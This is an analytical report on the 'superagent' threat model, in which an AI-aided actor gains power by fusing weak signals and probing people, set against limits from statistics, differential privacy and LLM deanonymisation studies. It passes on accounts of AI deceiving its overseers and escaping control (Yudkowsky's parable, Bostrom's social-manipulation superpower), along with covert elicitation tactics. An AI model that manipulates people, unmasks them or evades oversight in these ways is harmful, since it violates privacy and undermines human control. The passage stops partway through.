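# Superagents: the argument that AI could gain dangerous power from many weak signals and from acting on many parties at once

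## What a superagent is and what the argument claims

A superagent is an actor that sets and reaches goals far more efficiently and reliably than any single human. It may be one AI system, a group of AI systems working together, or people working with AI. Agency here means acting effectively on an environment in pursuit of one's goals, which is roughly the definition in LessWrong's reference entry *Agency*. Unlike a superintelligence, an intellect that outperforms people in practically every field, a superagent need not be smarter than the smartest humans. Much of its advantage would come from doing ordinary things more consistently than people can.

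A superagent is an AI that could follow far more variables than people can, work out hidden facts from many small clues, and deal with several people or institutions at the same time. According to the argument, these abilities might give it a great deal of power without a new weapon, a scientific breakthrough or any other single spectacular ability. If it used that power badly, it could cause catastrophic harm to a society or to humanity, including a lasting loss of human control.

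The word "superagent" has two other uses. In the theory of agents, it can mean a whole whose parts are themselves agents, as a firm consists of its employees, and theorists ask when such a group counts as one agent. The group does not have to be powerful, so even a slow and clumsy committee could qualify. The other use is optimistic and comes from *Superagency* (2024) by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The book treats AI as a question of human agency, people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. It uses "superagency" to mean that AI strengthens many individuals at once and the benefits spread through society, which is close to the opposite of this report's meaning, an actor that outmatches everybody else.

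### Ten properties

This section's opening definition comes from *Possible Principles of Superagency*, an essay that a writer using the name Mariven posted on LessWrong on 10 January 2026 and also on Substack. Some weeks later it had 14 points and no comments on LessWrong, so its claims have had little public scrutiny there.

Mariven expects a brief era of superagents before any superintelligent actor exists. The early ones will most likely be one or more people with "well-scaffolded" AI, meaning models inside software that gives them tools, memory and a division of labour. Mariven thinks this because humans still have a few properties vital to agency that AI systems have not fully acquired. Mariven does not name those properties, or say how long the era would last or why it would be brief. Mariven also doesn't draw a sharp line between superagents and everyone else. The relevant properties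 tend to go together at large scale, but a particular actor may have only some of them. For example, it might plan superhumanly well and be ordinary at everything else.

There are ten of these properties, and Mariven says only that a superagent *may* have each.

1. Directedness. The superagent monitors its own work and drops a line of effort that is going nowhere. People persist because they have already spent time or pride on it.
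2. Alignment. It keeps checking whether its behaviour serves its end. (The word refers here to an actor and its own goals, and has nothing to do with human values.) Mariven's example of failure is the protest, which in Mariven's view is almost never the best use of a given amount of effort for a cause.
3. Uninhibitedness. Courtesy, guilt, fairness and honour do not hold it back, though it still counts the cost of getting caught or losing trust. Mariven concedes that this amounts to psychopathy.
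4. Foresight. It avoids the mistakes that a quick check would have prevented, such as losing data for want of a backup. It can still make novel mistakes, or fail inside systems too complex to predict.
5. Parallelization. It runs many threads of work at once, where a person has one continuous line of reasoning.
6. Planning. It treats a distant date as clearly as tomorrow and starts work now. Mariven always leaves conference slides until the last week, even with two months' notice.
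7. Flow. It starts, switches and continues tasks with almost no friction and spends no willpower on doing so.
8. Deduction. It infers hidden facts from large amounts of seemingly unrelated data.
9. Experimentation. It acts on a system, or on several at once, so as to influence them subtly and learn about them.
10. Meta-agency. It regards itself as a system to improve, and looks for its own bottlenecks.

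A very disciplined person with a very good staff would have most of these traits. Mariven acknowledges that people vary widely on most of them and can work to improve, and that large organisations such as Google or the Mossad already act superagentically in many of these ways. Mariven thinks Deduction and Experimentation are where a superagent might, in a restricted sense, act superintelligently, and the argument about power depends on these two.

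### Reading traces and drawing out more

Any person, firm or ministry affects the things around it, and some of those effects depend on its internal state, meaning what it knows, wants or intends. An observer who sees such an effect and knows how it depends on the state learns something about the state. Mariven's example is an email that goes unanswered for 24 hours. If annoyed correspondents leave an email that long 30 per cent of the time and contented ones 25 per cent of the time, the silence is 1.2 times as likely from an annoyed person. An observer who started at even odds should then move only to about 55 per cent. But the same person has also chosen certain words, declined a meeting and stopped copying in a colleague, and where such clues are independent of one another, their ratios multiply.

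People already do this with a face or a tone of voice. But they cannot cross-reference everything someone has said and done, track how it changes over time, and compare it all with that person's known goals. Mariven claims that an actor with enough data and consistent computation could, and that the result would look like telepathy.

Mariven says this works only if the actor has access to enough data and good models of how the hidden state shapes each trace, and if one state fits all the data vastly better than its rivals do. The condition about fit rules out many cases. For example, if a minister has not yet decided how to vote, no number of traces will reveal the decision. Mariven also claims, more boldly, that people very often already have the data that would answer many of their most important questions and lack only the consistency to collect and process it. The essay offers no worked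 example or measurement to support this, so sceptics have good reason to question it.

Through experimentation, an actor can choose what to find out instead of relying on whatever traces the other party happens to leave. For example, a seller who wants to know whether a buyer is in a hurry can quote one price for delivery this week and a lower one for delivery next month. The seller learns about the buyer's deadline from the choice and earns money either way. In Mariven's general version, one action can change the other party's state to the actor's benefit, elicit information, and preserve or widen the actor's options for doing both again. A person drafting a message can keep perhaps a couple of these aims in mind, while a superagent might weigh all of them for every message it sent.

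Mariven measures how informative an action is by the entropy of the responses that the actor expects, which is to say by how unsure the actor is beforehand about what the other party will do. Two equally likely responses give one bit of entropy, and a response that the actor can foresee with certainty gives none. This measure is exact only where the hidden state fixes the response. In general, the information that an action *a* yields about a state S through a response R is

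H(R | a) − H(R | S, a),

where H stands for entropy. The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the response that would remain even for someone who knew the state. If the buyer picks a delivery date by tossing a coin, the entropy of the response is a full bit and the seller learns nothing about the deadline. Human behaviour has a lot of coin-tossing in it, so probing people will usually yield less than the essay's measure implies.

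Mariven also describes how the target would experience this. A message half-implies something the target cares about, or rests on an assumption they know to be false, and they feel an urge to correct it. Their reply contains what the superagent wanted to know. The target never feels influenced, only that they have something to say. Internet trolls provoke replies in much the same way.

Mariven writes only briefly about dealing with several parties at once. Humans often deal with one party at a time, the essay argues, because relations among three or more are hard to keep in mind, and an actor with a larger mental workspace may not have this problem. The closest example is under Uninhibitedness. A person who wants a collaborator agonises for hours over one cold email and then does not send it. A superagent sends the email, along with slight variants to ten other people, having judged that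 the recipients are not comparing their emails. The tactic depends on that judgement, since it may fail once two of the recipients talk.

### Two older versions of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a parable set on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, carrying one bit per second, and after about a month and a half humanity has some 4.2 million bits, which turn out to encode a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and from a handful of them physicists infer much of the physics of another universe. Much later, people realise that the senders are slow and not very bright. They study the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk their way into internet access. Then they pay someone who doesn't know their purpose to mix some vials, whose contents assemble into tiny machines. For the senders,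 who represent humanity facing an AI, all of this takes three days.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks these limits lie far above anything humans have achieved.

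A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered Yudkowsky in 2023. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, so no webcam could show that masses attract. The first few frames rule out a great many possible worlds, but frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first twenty. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to build special apparatus that shut out wind and vibration. titotal concludes that an observer needs suitable observations to make deductions, however intelligent it is. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would rate relativity as fairly likely. If Yudkowsky meant only that the machine would think of relativity, the criticism is much weaker.

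For superagents, the physicist's objection is stronger against Deduction than against Experimentation. A probing action is a small experiment designed for a purpose, so an actor that can run many of them is not limited to the frames it happened to receive. But it needs permission or opportunity to run them, and its subjects may notice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use strategizing to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. It might begin with one narrow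 strength and use it to build the others, for instance by applying its skill in AI research to improve its social skills. Mariven's Deduction and Experimentation describe how an actor might strategize and manipulate effectively without first being brilliant at anything.

### The argument as a chain of six links

Mariven does not argue that superagents will cause a catastrophe. Judging whether they could requires a threat model, which *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Bales compares this to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to prove that any of them will happen. A threat model can also be conditional, assuming certain claims about the future and asking what would follow. Bales's own model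 concerns many AI harms, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, that make one another worse. Bales divides the model into separate claims and assesses each one.

The superagent argument divides in the same way. Given that an actor with Mariven's ten properties exists, it runs as follows.

1. People and institutions leak traces of what they know, want and intend.
2. The actor can combine these traces to infer what is hidden.
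3. Its own actions can draw out more than it would learn by waiting.
4. It can handle several parties jointly, taking account of how they affect one another.
5. The resulting gains accumulate into very large power.
6. The actor uses that power harmfully.

The argument as a whole is less likely to hold than any one of its six links. If each link held with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, all six would hold with a probability of about 0.26. That number is only an illustration, and each link can also hold to different degrees. For example, combining traces may work well for predicting what someone will buy but badly for predicting what a cabinet will do next year.

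Mariven uses general principles and everyday examples, but no data, to support the claims about leaking, combining and drawing out traces. On handling several parties jointly, Mariven only remarks on human limits and suggests that superagents may escape them.

Mariven says almost nothing about how a superagent would accumulate power. The essay notes that a superagent may choose actions that expand its future options, which is a reason to expect some growth, but it does not discuss rivals, defences or diminishing returns. This is a large gap. Bales, for example, assumes that no single actor will decisively dominate the world in the coming decades, and anyone who shares that assumption has to reject the fifth link in its strongest form.

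Mariven explicitly leaves open whether a superagent would do harm. Its goals or restraints may include respect for other people, and it may then act on that respect more effectively than an ordinary person would. Mariven expects the early superagents to be people equipped with AI, so whether they do harm would depend at first on what those people want. An AI that did exactly as its users wished would not protect others from those users.

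## Combining many weak signals, and where the gain stops

Mariven's claim that many small clues can add up to a confident conclusion rests on Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and its log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Every observation has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For n independent observations,

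log-odds afterwards = log-odds beforehand + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

A ratio above 1 raises the total, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 doesn't change it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Trading firms use the same sum to combine many weak signals about a price.

Two signals are independent here if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, seeing one does not change how likely the other is. Clues about a real person rarely meet this condition in full.

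### A leaker in a large firm

Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000, or log-odds of −6.9, that a given employee of a large firm is passing documents to a competitor. An investigator who wants to be 99 per cent sure needs odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.6, so the evidence has to raise the log-odds by 11.5 nats.

The investigator has only weak yes/no signals, such as whether the employee logged in late on a certain evening. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 when present and 1/1.2 when absent, so a leaker shows it 6 times in 11 and an innocent employee 5 times in 11. If every signal pointed the right way, each would add 0.182 nats (the natural logarithm of 1.2), and 64 of them would be enough.

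But each signal is absent in a leaker 5 times in 11, and each absence subtracts 0.182 nats. The expected gain is therefore only (6/11 − 5/11) × 0.182 ≈ 0.0166 nats per signal. At that rate the investigator needs about 694 signals.

Even 694 signals give 99 per cent confidence only on average. The total evidence varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.8 nats, so roughly one real leaker in six would still look more likely innocent than guilty. To reach 99 per cent confidence for 95 in 100 leakers, the investigator would need about 1,360 signals.

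A computer could keep this tally for the whole payroll, so up to this point the arithmetic favours Mariven.

### Signals that share a cause

An ill employee answers emails late, skips meetings and logs in at odd hours. An investigator who treats these as independent clues counts the illness several times.

If every pair among n signals has the same correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one signal. For independent signals it would be 1/n times. The correlated set is therefore worth only

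n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent signals, which is its effective number. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

A leaker shows about 379 of the 694 signals on average and an innocent employee about 315. If the signals are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 13, so the averages are 4.8 standard deviations apart and the groups barely overlap. Correlation between signals doesn't change the averages, but it widens the spread. With r = 0.05, a correlation too slight for most people to notice, the standard deviation rises to about 78 and the separation falls to 0.8 standard deviations.

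| Correlation between signals | What 694 signals are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 694 | no limit | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 88 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |

Collecting more signals of the same kind hardly helps. If the correlation between signals is r = 0.05, a million of them carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. That is a third of a nat on average, which moves the odds from 1:1,000 to about 1:720.

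An investigator who overlooks the correlation is worse off than one who has learned little. This investigator combines the ratios as if they were independent and becomes 99 per cent sure that anyone with 379 or more signals is a leaker. But the count has a standard deviation of 78 among innocent employees, so about a fifth of them reach 379 by chance. For every real leaker, the investigator would be almost certain that some 200 innocent people were guilty.

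The cap applies only to signals that share a cause. Signals from unrelated sources still add up, and about 35 such sources, each worth its maximum of 20, would reach the 694. An investigator who can observe the shared cause can also correct for it, for example by no longer counting late emails against someone known to be ill. So a superagent with a hundred thousand of a person's emails might know less about them than one with a few hundred emails, some bank records and a travel history.

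### Bias that more data does not remove

The investigator also has to get the likelihood ratios from somewhere, usually from data about other people, and that data may be skewed. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage this does to an average. An agency had asked him whether to trust a 5 per cent survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80 per cent of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answers with an exact identity:

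error of the sample average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. In a random sample ρ is close to zero, but it usually isn't when people choose whether to respond.

If the data cover half the population, the square root equals 1, and a ρ of 0.05 gives an error of 0.05σ. That is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. Half of the American electorate in 2016 was about 115 million people.

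Meng estimated ρ from a large survey of the 2016 presidential election and found about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation that small gives 2.3 million self-reports the same expected error as about 400 randomly chosen ones. If the true share were 50 per cent, the big sample would miss it by about 2.5 percentage points, but its conventional margin of error would be under 0.1 points. Meng calls this the "big data paradox", because more data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

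Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains only people who responded. Meng could estimate ρ because the election later revealed the true shares.

Vaccination surveys allowed another such check. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official counts of first doses. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May, giving 70 per cent when the official figure was 53 (*Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, Harvard Gazette, 2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. An Ipsos online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random selection of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its margin of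 error covered the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Facebook survey's weekly responses were about as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Known imbalances explain part of the error. The Facebook survey had too few people without a degree and did not correct for education or race. But the Census Bureau's survey corrected for both, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports similar errors in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for one with 2,700.

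The paradox has limits. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, attributes it to error bars that count sampling error but not bias, so error bars that included bias would remove the false confidence, though not the error. Near-complete records also avoid the paradox. With the same ρ of 0.05, data on 99 per cent of a population is as accurate as a random sample of about 39,600 people. The Facebook survey, although wrong about levels, ranked the American states much better in May than it had in March.

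Meng's identity concerns averages over a population, and he treats predictions about individuals as a harder problem. But the leaker example shows how a shared bias would harm those predictions too. Suppose an innocent employee likes to work late and so shows the signals 6 times in 11, as a leaker would. The investigator's log-odds that the employee is the leaker then rise by an average of 0.0166 per signal for as long as the watching continues. After 694 signals the investigator is on average 99 per cent sure that the innocent employee is the leaker, and after twice as many the odds are about ten million to one.

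### Patterns found by searching

Someone also has to decide which signals to use, and a machine can search far more candidates than a person can. Suppose the investigator has records of 100 past leakers and 100 innocent employees, and a computer tests 10,000 signals that have nothing to do with leaking. A genuine signal from the example differs by about 9 percentage points between the two groups. By luck, roughly a fifth of the worthless signals, or about 2,000, will show a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. A rule built on these signals would sort the 200 past cases very well and fail on the next employee.

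Geneticists met this problem early, because they test very many DNA variants against a single trait. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, tested 1,385,132 variants. At the 5 per cent significance level common in other sciences, about 69,000 would pass even if none were connected with height. They used a threshold of 5 in 100 million, at which fewer than one false pass is expected. They also corrected for the "winner's curse": variants that pass a strict test tend to look more strongly connected with the trait than they are, because they passed partly by luck.

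A strict threshold requires a lot of data. For a genuine signal of ratio 1.2 to have an even chance of passing that threshold, the investigator would need about 1,800 known leakers and as many employees known to be innocent. If one employee in a thousand leaks, finding that many leakers would take the complete histories of nearly two million people. Testing the selected signals on fresh cases is a safeguard that needs less data, but the truth about those cases must also be known, and for rare events there may be none left.

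### Signals from people who know they are watched

Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are true, but people sometimes have reasons to withhold or falsify them. In TechTarget's *The big data paradox, or why no one thought Trump would win*, Meng says the size of the 2016 surveys helped to hide the absence of people who planned to vote for Trump but did not want to say so.

A leaker has a stronger motive to mislead than a shy voter. Suppose the leaker learns which half of the signals the investigator watches most closely, and behaves exactly like an innocent colleague on those. Each of those signals now lowers the log-odds by 0.0166 on average and each of the others raises them by the same amount, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. An investigator who knows which signals the leaker controls can drop them and look for others, but otherwise collecting more of the same mixture won't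 make up for the loss. The leaker might also plant signals that incriminate a colleague.

This defence depends on the target knowing which signals to disguise, and it is hard to guess which faint ones matter. A person can choose careful words in an email but can hardly manage thousands of habits at once. So a superagent would have the most advantage over people who do not suspect it, and less over a foreign ministry or an intelligence service, which expects observers and trains its staff to mislead them.

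### Height from 12,111 genetic variants

Geneticists predict height from DNA by adding up thousands of tiny effects. To compute a polygenic score, they multiply the number of copies a person carries of each relevant variant (0, 1 or 2) by that variant's estimated effect, then add up the results. The score has the same form as the sum of log likelihood ratios.

The first three genome-wide studies of height had more than 50,000 samples in total and found 54 places in the genome that explained only about 5 per cent of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. In 2010 a consortium with more than 180,000 people found 180 places, which explained about 10 per cent, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. Yengo and colleagues then studied 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants. In tests on people outside the original sample,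 these variants together accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry.

Explaining 40 per cent of the variance in height is remarkable for such weak signals, but it leaves 60 per cent unexplained. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 between score and height. If the heights of a group of men have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, predictions from the score will still have a typical error of about 5.4 centimetres.

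The conditions were unusually favourable. Height is easy to measure in millions of people, and people can't change their genomes to mislead researchers. The researchers also selected variants that were nearly independent. Even so, the score explains only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variance in height in populations of non-European ancestry. Three quarters of the participants were of predominantly European ancestry, and many of the variants are markers that people inherit along with the variant that actually affects growth. How often the two occur together differs between populations, as does how common each variant is, and Yengo and colleagues consider these differences the likely explanation.

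The gain in predicting height has also nearly stopped. The 12,111 variants account for almost everything that common variants of this kind can explain, so data from another five million Europeans would add little. Twin studies put the heritable share of height at around 80 per cent, and the part that common variants don't explain must come from other signals, such as rarer variants. Most things a superagent would want to know about a person are harder to predict than height. Intentions, for example, change from week to week, and nobody has a record of five million of them to learn from.

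### Capping the evidence

When a signal comes from a database and not from a person's behaviour, the database's owner can limit how much it reveals. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim made clear why this is needed. They studied a database that holds one secret bit about each person, such as whether they have a certain illness. An outsider can ask how many people in any chosen subset have the illness, and the database returns a slightly wrong number. Dinur and Nissim showed that with enough of these answers, the outsider can reconstruct almost the whole database.

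The method works by elimination. Suppose a database covers 10,000 people and the counts it gives are never wrong by more than 5. The outsider asks for the count in a random half of the population and compares it with the count from a candidate version of the database. If the candidate is wrong about 2,000 people, its count will differ from the true count by more than 10 on nearly two in three such questions. The errors can't explain a difference that large, so the outsider can discard the candidate. After 10,000 questions, practically no candidate that is wrong about 2,000 people survives. The outsider doesn't have to check the candidates one by one, because linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a good one quickly.

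Dinur and Nissim's result holds for errors well below the square root of the number of people, which here is 100. It holds even if an opponent picks the errors, as long as none exceeds the limit. The outsider avoids the problem of correlated signals by choosing questions that overlap at random. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an introduction to the subject, credits Dinur and Nissim's result with leading directly to the definition of differential privacy.

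Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a procedure that releases information from a database, usually after adding random noise. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is the standard textbook. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. The evidence a release gives about that person, measured as a log likelihood ratio, is therefore at most ε, whatever else the observer already knows.

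The weak signal in the leaker example is a private release of this kind. If each person answers a yes/no question truthfully 6 times in 11 and falsely the other 5, an answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or 1/1.2, and ε is 0.182.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) calls composition the most important property of differential privacy: if several analyses of the same people's data are each private, they are also private together, though the guarantee weakens with each analysis. In the basic version, k releases with a cap of ε each have a joint cap of kε. This limit holds even when the observer chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as a probing actor would. In the example, fewer than 64 answers therefore cannot move anyone from odds of 1 to 1,000 to 99 per cent confidence.

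The simple sum describes the worst case, in which every release points the same way. Losses usually cancel in part, so the investigator needed 694 signals rather than 64. Tighter accounting allows a tiny chance of exceeding the cap, and the total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

Differential privacy prevents the Dinur–Nissim attack by making answers less accurate as the number of questions grows. Suppose the owner of the 10,000-person database allows a total ε of 1 across 10,000 questions. If the ε for each question is simply added up, each answer needs noise of about 10,000, as large as the database itself. Tighter accounting reduces the noise to several hundred, which still defeats the attack but is also too much for many honest purposes. In *Differential privacy*, a later survey, Dwork accepts that answering many questions greatly reduces usefulness,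 and reviews ways to recover some of it.

The guarantee gives only narrow protection against a superagent. It covers what an organisation releases under these rules, but not the emails and purchases that people leave exposed. It also permits conclusions about people in general, which an actor can then apply to somebody who was never in the database. And each organisation usually sets its own cap, but anyone who collects all the releases can combine the evidence. If ten agencies each allow an ε of 1 about the same person, the total is 10, enough in the worst case to turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 22 to 1.

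## What scattered traces reveal about people

Researchers have measured for more than a decade how much people reveal through the posts, comments and ratings they leave online. Language models now recover a person's city, or the name behind a pseudonym, surprisingly often. Predictions of how someone's life will turn out a few years later are still poor, even when based on thousands of facts about the person's childhood.

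### Personality and income from Facebook

Early studies used Facebook "Likes", which people click to show approval of a page, a photo or a friend's post. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel statistically condensed a table of 55,000 possible Likes into 100 numbers per person, then used those numbers to predict various characteristics of the users. Condensing merges Likes that tend to occur together, so Likes for ten running clubs no longer count as ten separate clues.

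*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, which corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variance. The typical error is only about 10 per cent smaller than if one guessed the average income for everyone. Adding facts such as age and education raised the correlation to at most 0.49.

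Personality is no easier to infer from digital traces. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which found correlations between digital traces and five standard personality traits ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. An advertiser with a million customers can profit from a correlation of 0.4 because small improvements add up over many people, but the same correlation is much less useful for judging whether one particular colleague is an extravert.

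### Attributes from Reddit comments

Much of what people leave online is prose, which is harder to analyse than likes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth. In their illustration of the method, a user complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

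GPT-4's first guess matched the label given by Staab and colleagues for 85.5 per cent of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses matched for 95.2 per cent. Staab and colleagues had labelled the profiles by reading them with the help of search engines and the names of the discussion groups, and the users never confirmed the labels. The researchers labelled an attribute only where they found a clue to it, and they scored the models only on labels of which they were at least "quite certain". That left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels, so the 85.5 per cent covers only the cases, about a quarter of the total, in which a careful human reader could also infer the attribute.

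GPT-4 identified people's sex correctly 97.8 per cent of the time, though guessing at random would get about half right. Its 86.2 per cent accuracy on location is more impressive, because the answer could be anywhere in the world. It did worst on income, at 62.5 per cent, although it only had to choose a range.

Removing the obvious clues protected people's privacy only partly. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that deletes places, names, dates, ages and numbers, but leaves indirect clues such as a mention of a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to about 55 per cent. For clues the labellers had rated very easy, accuracy across the tested attributes fell from 85 to 44 per cent, but for clues of middling difficulty it fell only from 78 to 64.

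Staab and colleagues needed about 112 hours to label the profiles, and they estimate that the models did the same work 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply. The study measures the models' advantage over people in speed and cost. It could hardly have shown that models can infer things people can't, because human readers supplied the correct answers.

### Putting names to pseudonyms

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people, not just infer their attributes. To check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who link to their own LinkedIn page, and removed the names and links from their profiles. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for the rest. Its precision (the share of its answers that were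 right) was 90 per cent, and its recall (the share of all targets it found) was 67 per cent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

The same researchers also ran the search in the other direction, using a program to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 accounts. The simplest method compares lists of attributes such as employer, city and programming language. It adapts the technique Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. A stronger method has a language model summarise every account and then looks for the most similar summaries. The strongest also has a reasoning model compare the 100 closest candidates and rate its confidence in the match.

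| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similar summaries, then a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The strongest method had a recall of about 68 per cent at 90 per cent precision when it had 1,000 accounts to choose from, and its recall was only 13 points lower with a pool 89 times larger.

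Another of their tests comes closest to measuring directly how weak signals add up. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the site's largest film forum and also in smaller ones. They reduced each user's posts to two lists of films and approximate ratings, one from the large forum and one from the smaller ones, and had the program match the lists. Overall it found 8.5 per cent of users at 90 per cent precision, but its success depended heavily on how many films appeared in both lists. It found 3.1 per cent of users with one shared film and 48.1 per cent with ten or more. Opinions on ten films are often enough to pick one person out of nearly ten thousand, even though a liking for any one popular film reveals almost nothing about who someone is.

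A gap in time does not reliably prevent matching either. When the researchers split users' Reddit histories into two halves a year apart, the program matched the halves for a third of the users, at 99 per cent precision in a pool of 10,000.

The agent would probably do worse outside this test. The Hacker News users had published their own names, so they had probably been careless about other clues as well. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who are trying to hide, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same. Even if it does, lower recall would mean that a larger share of the agent's identifications are wrong. If it made the same 25 wrong identifications but only a tenth as many correct ones, or 23, it would name the wrong person more than half the time.

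The other reason is that, in the main tests, every target is guaranteed to be somewhere in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also estimated performance when only one target in 10,000 has a matching account, and report a recall of about 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision. Among a million targets, 100 would have a matching account and the program would find 9 of them. To keep its precision at 90 per cent, it could make only one false match among all the others. The researchers tested the program on 5,000 people without a match, far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million. Even if it made no false matches among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, and then nearly all of its matches would be wrong.

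Text may also lack identifying clues. Lermen and colleagues mention an evaluation in which language models identified people from Wikipedia text at high rates, but even the best models struggled with anonymised court decisions. The new methods mostly rely on what people write about. Recognising authors by style alone is a separate line of research, and its standard shared tests use around 100 authors, far fewer than these pools contain.

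As in the Reddit study, Lermen and colleagues claim that models make a skilled investigator's work cheap, not that models find more than the investigator would. This fits Mariven's claim that people often already have the data and lack only the consistency to process it.

### Predicting how lives turn out

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large American cities. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used its data to predict six later outcomes, including school grades at age 15, eviction and job loss. About 160 teams took part, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Some built their models on theory and earlier research, and others started from as many variables as they could get.

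To predict the grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected between birth and age nine from parents, teachers and the children themselves, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers scored the predictions on children whose grades they had held back. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. The best team scored 0.19, so its typical error was about 10 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. Using Facebook Likes to predict income reduces the error by roughly the same amount. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

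Some of the Challenge's organisers wanted to know why. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), a team interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best algorithm predicted. Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of any prediction into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X everything on record about the person, and f(X) the prediction, then

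average squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term is the irreducible error, the spread in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. No algorithm can remove it, because any algorithm must give those people the same prediction. The second term is the learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for such people. Better methods or more training cases can reduce it.

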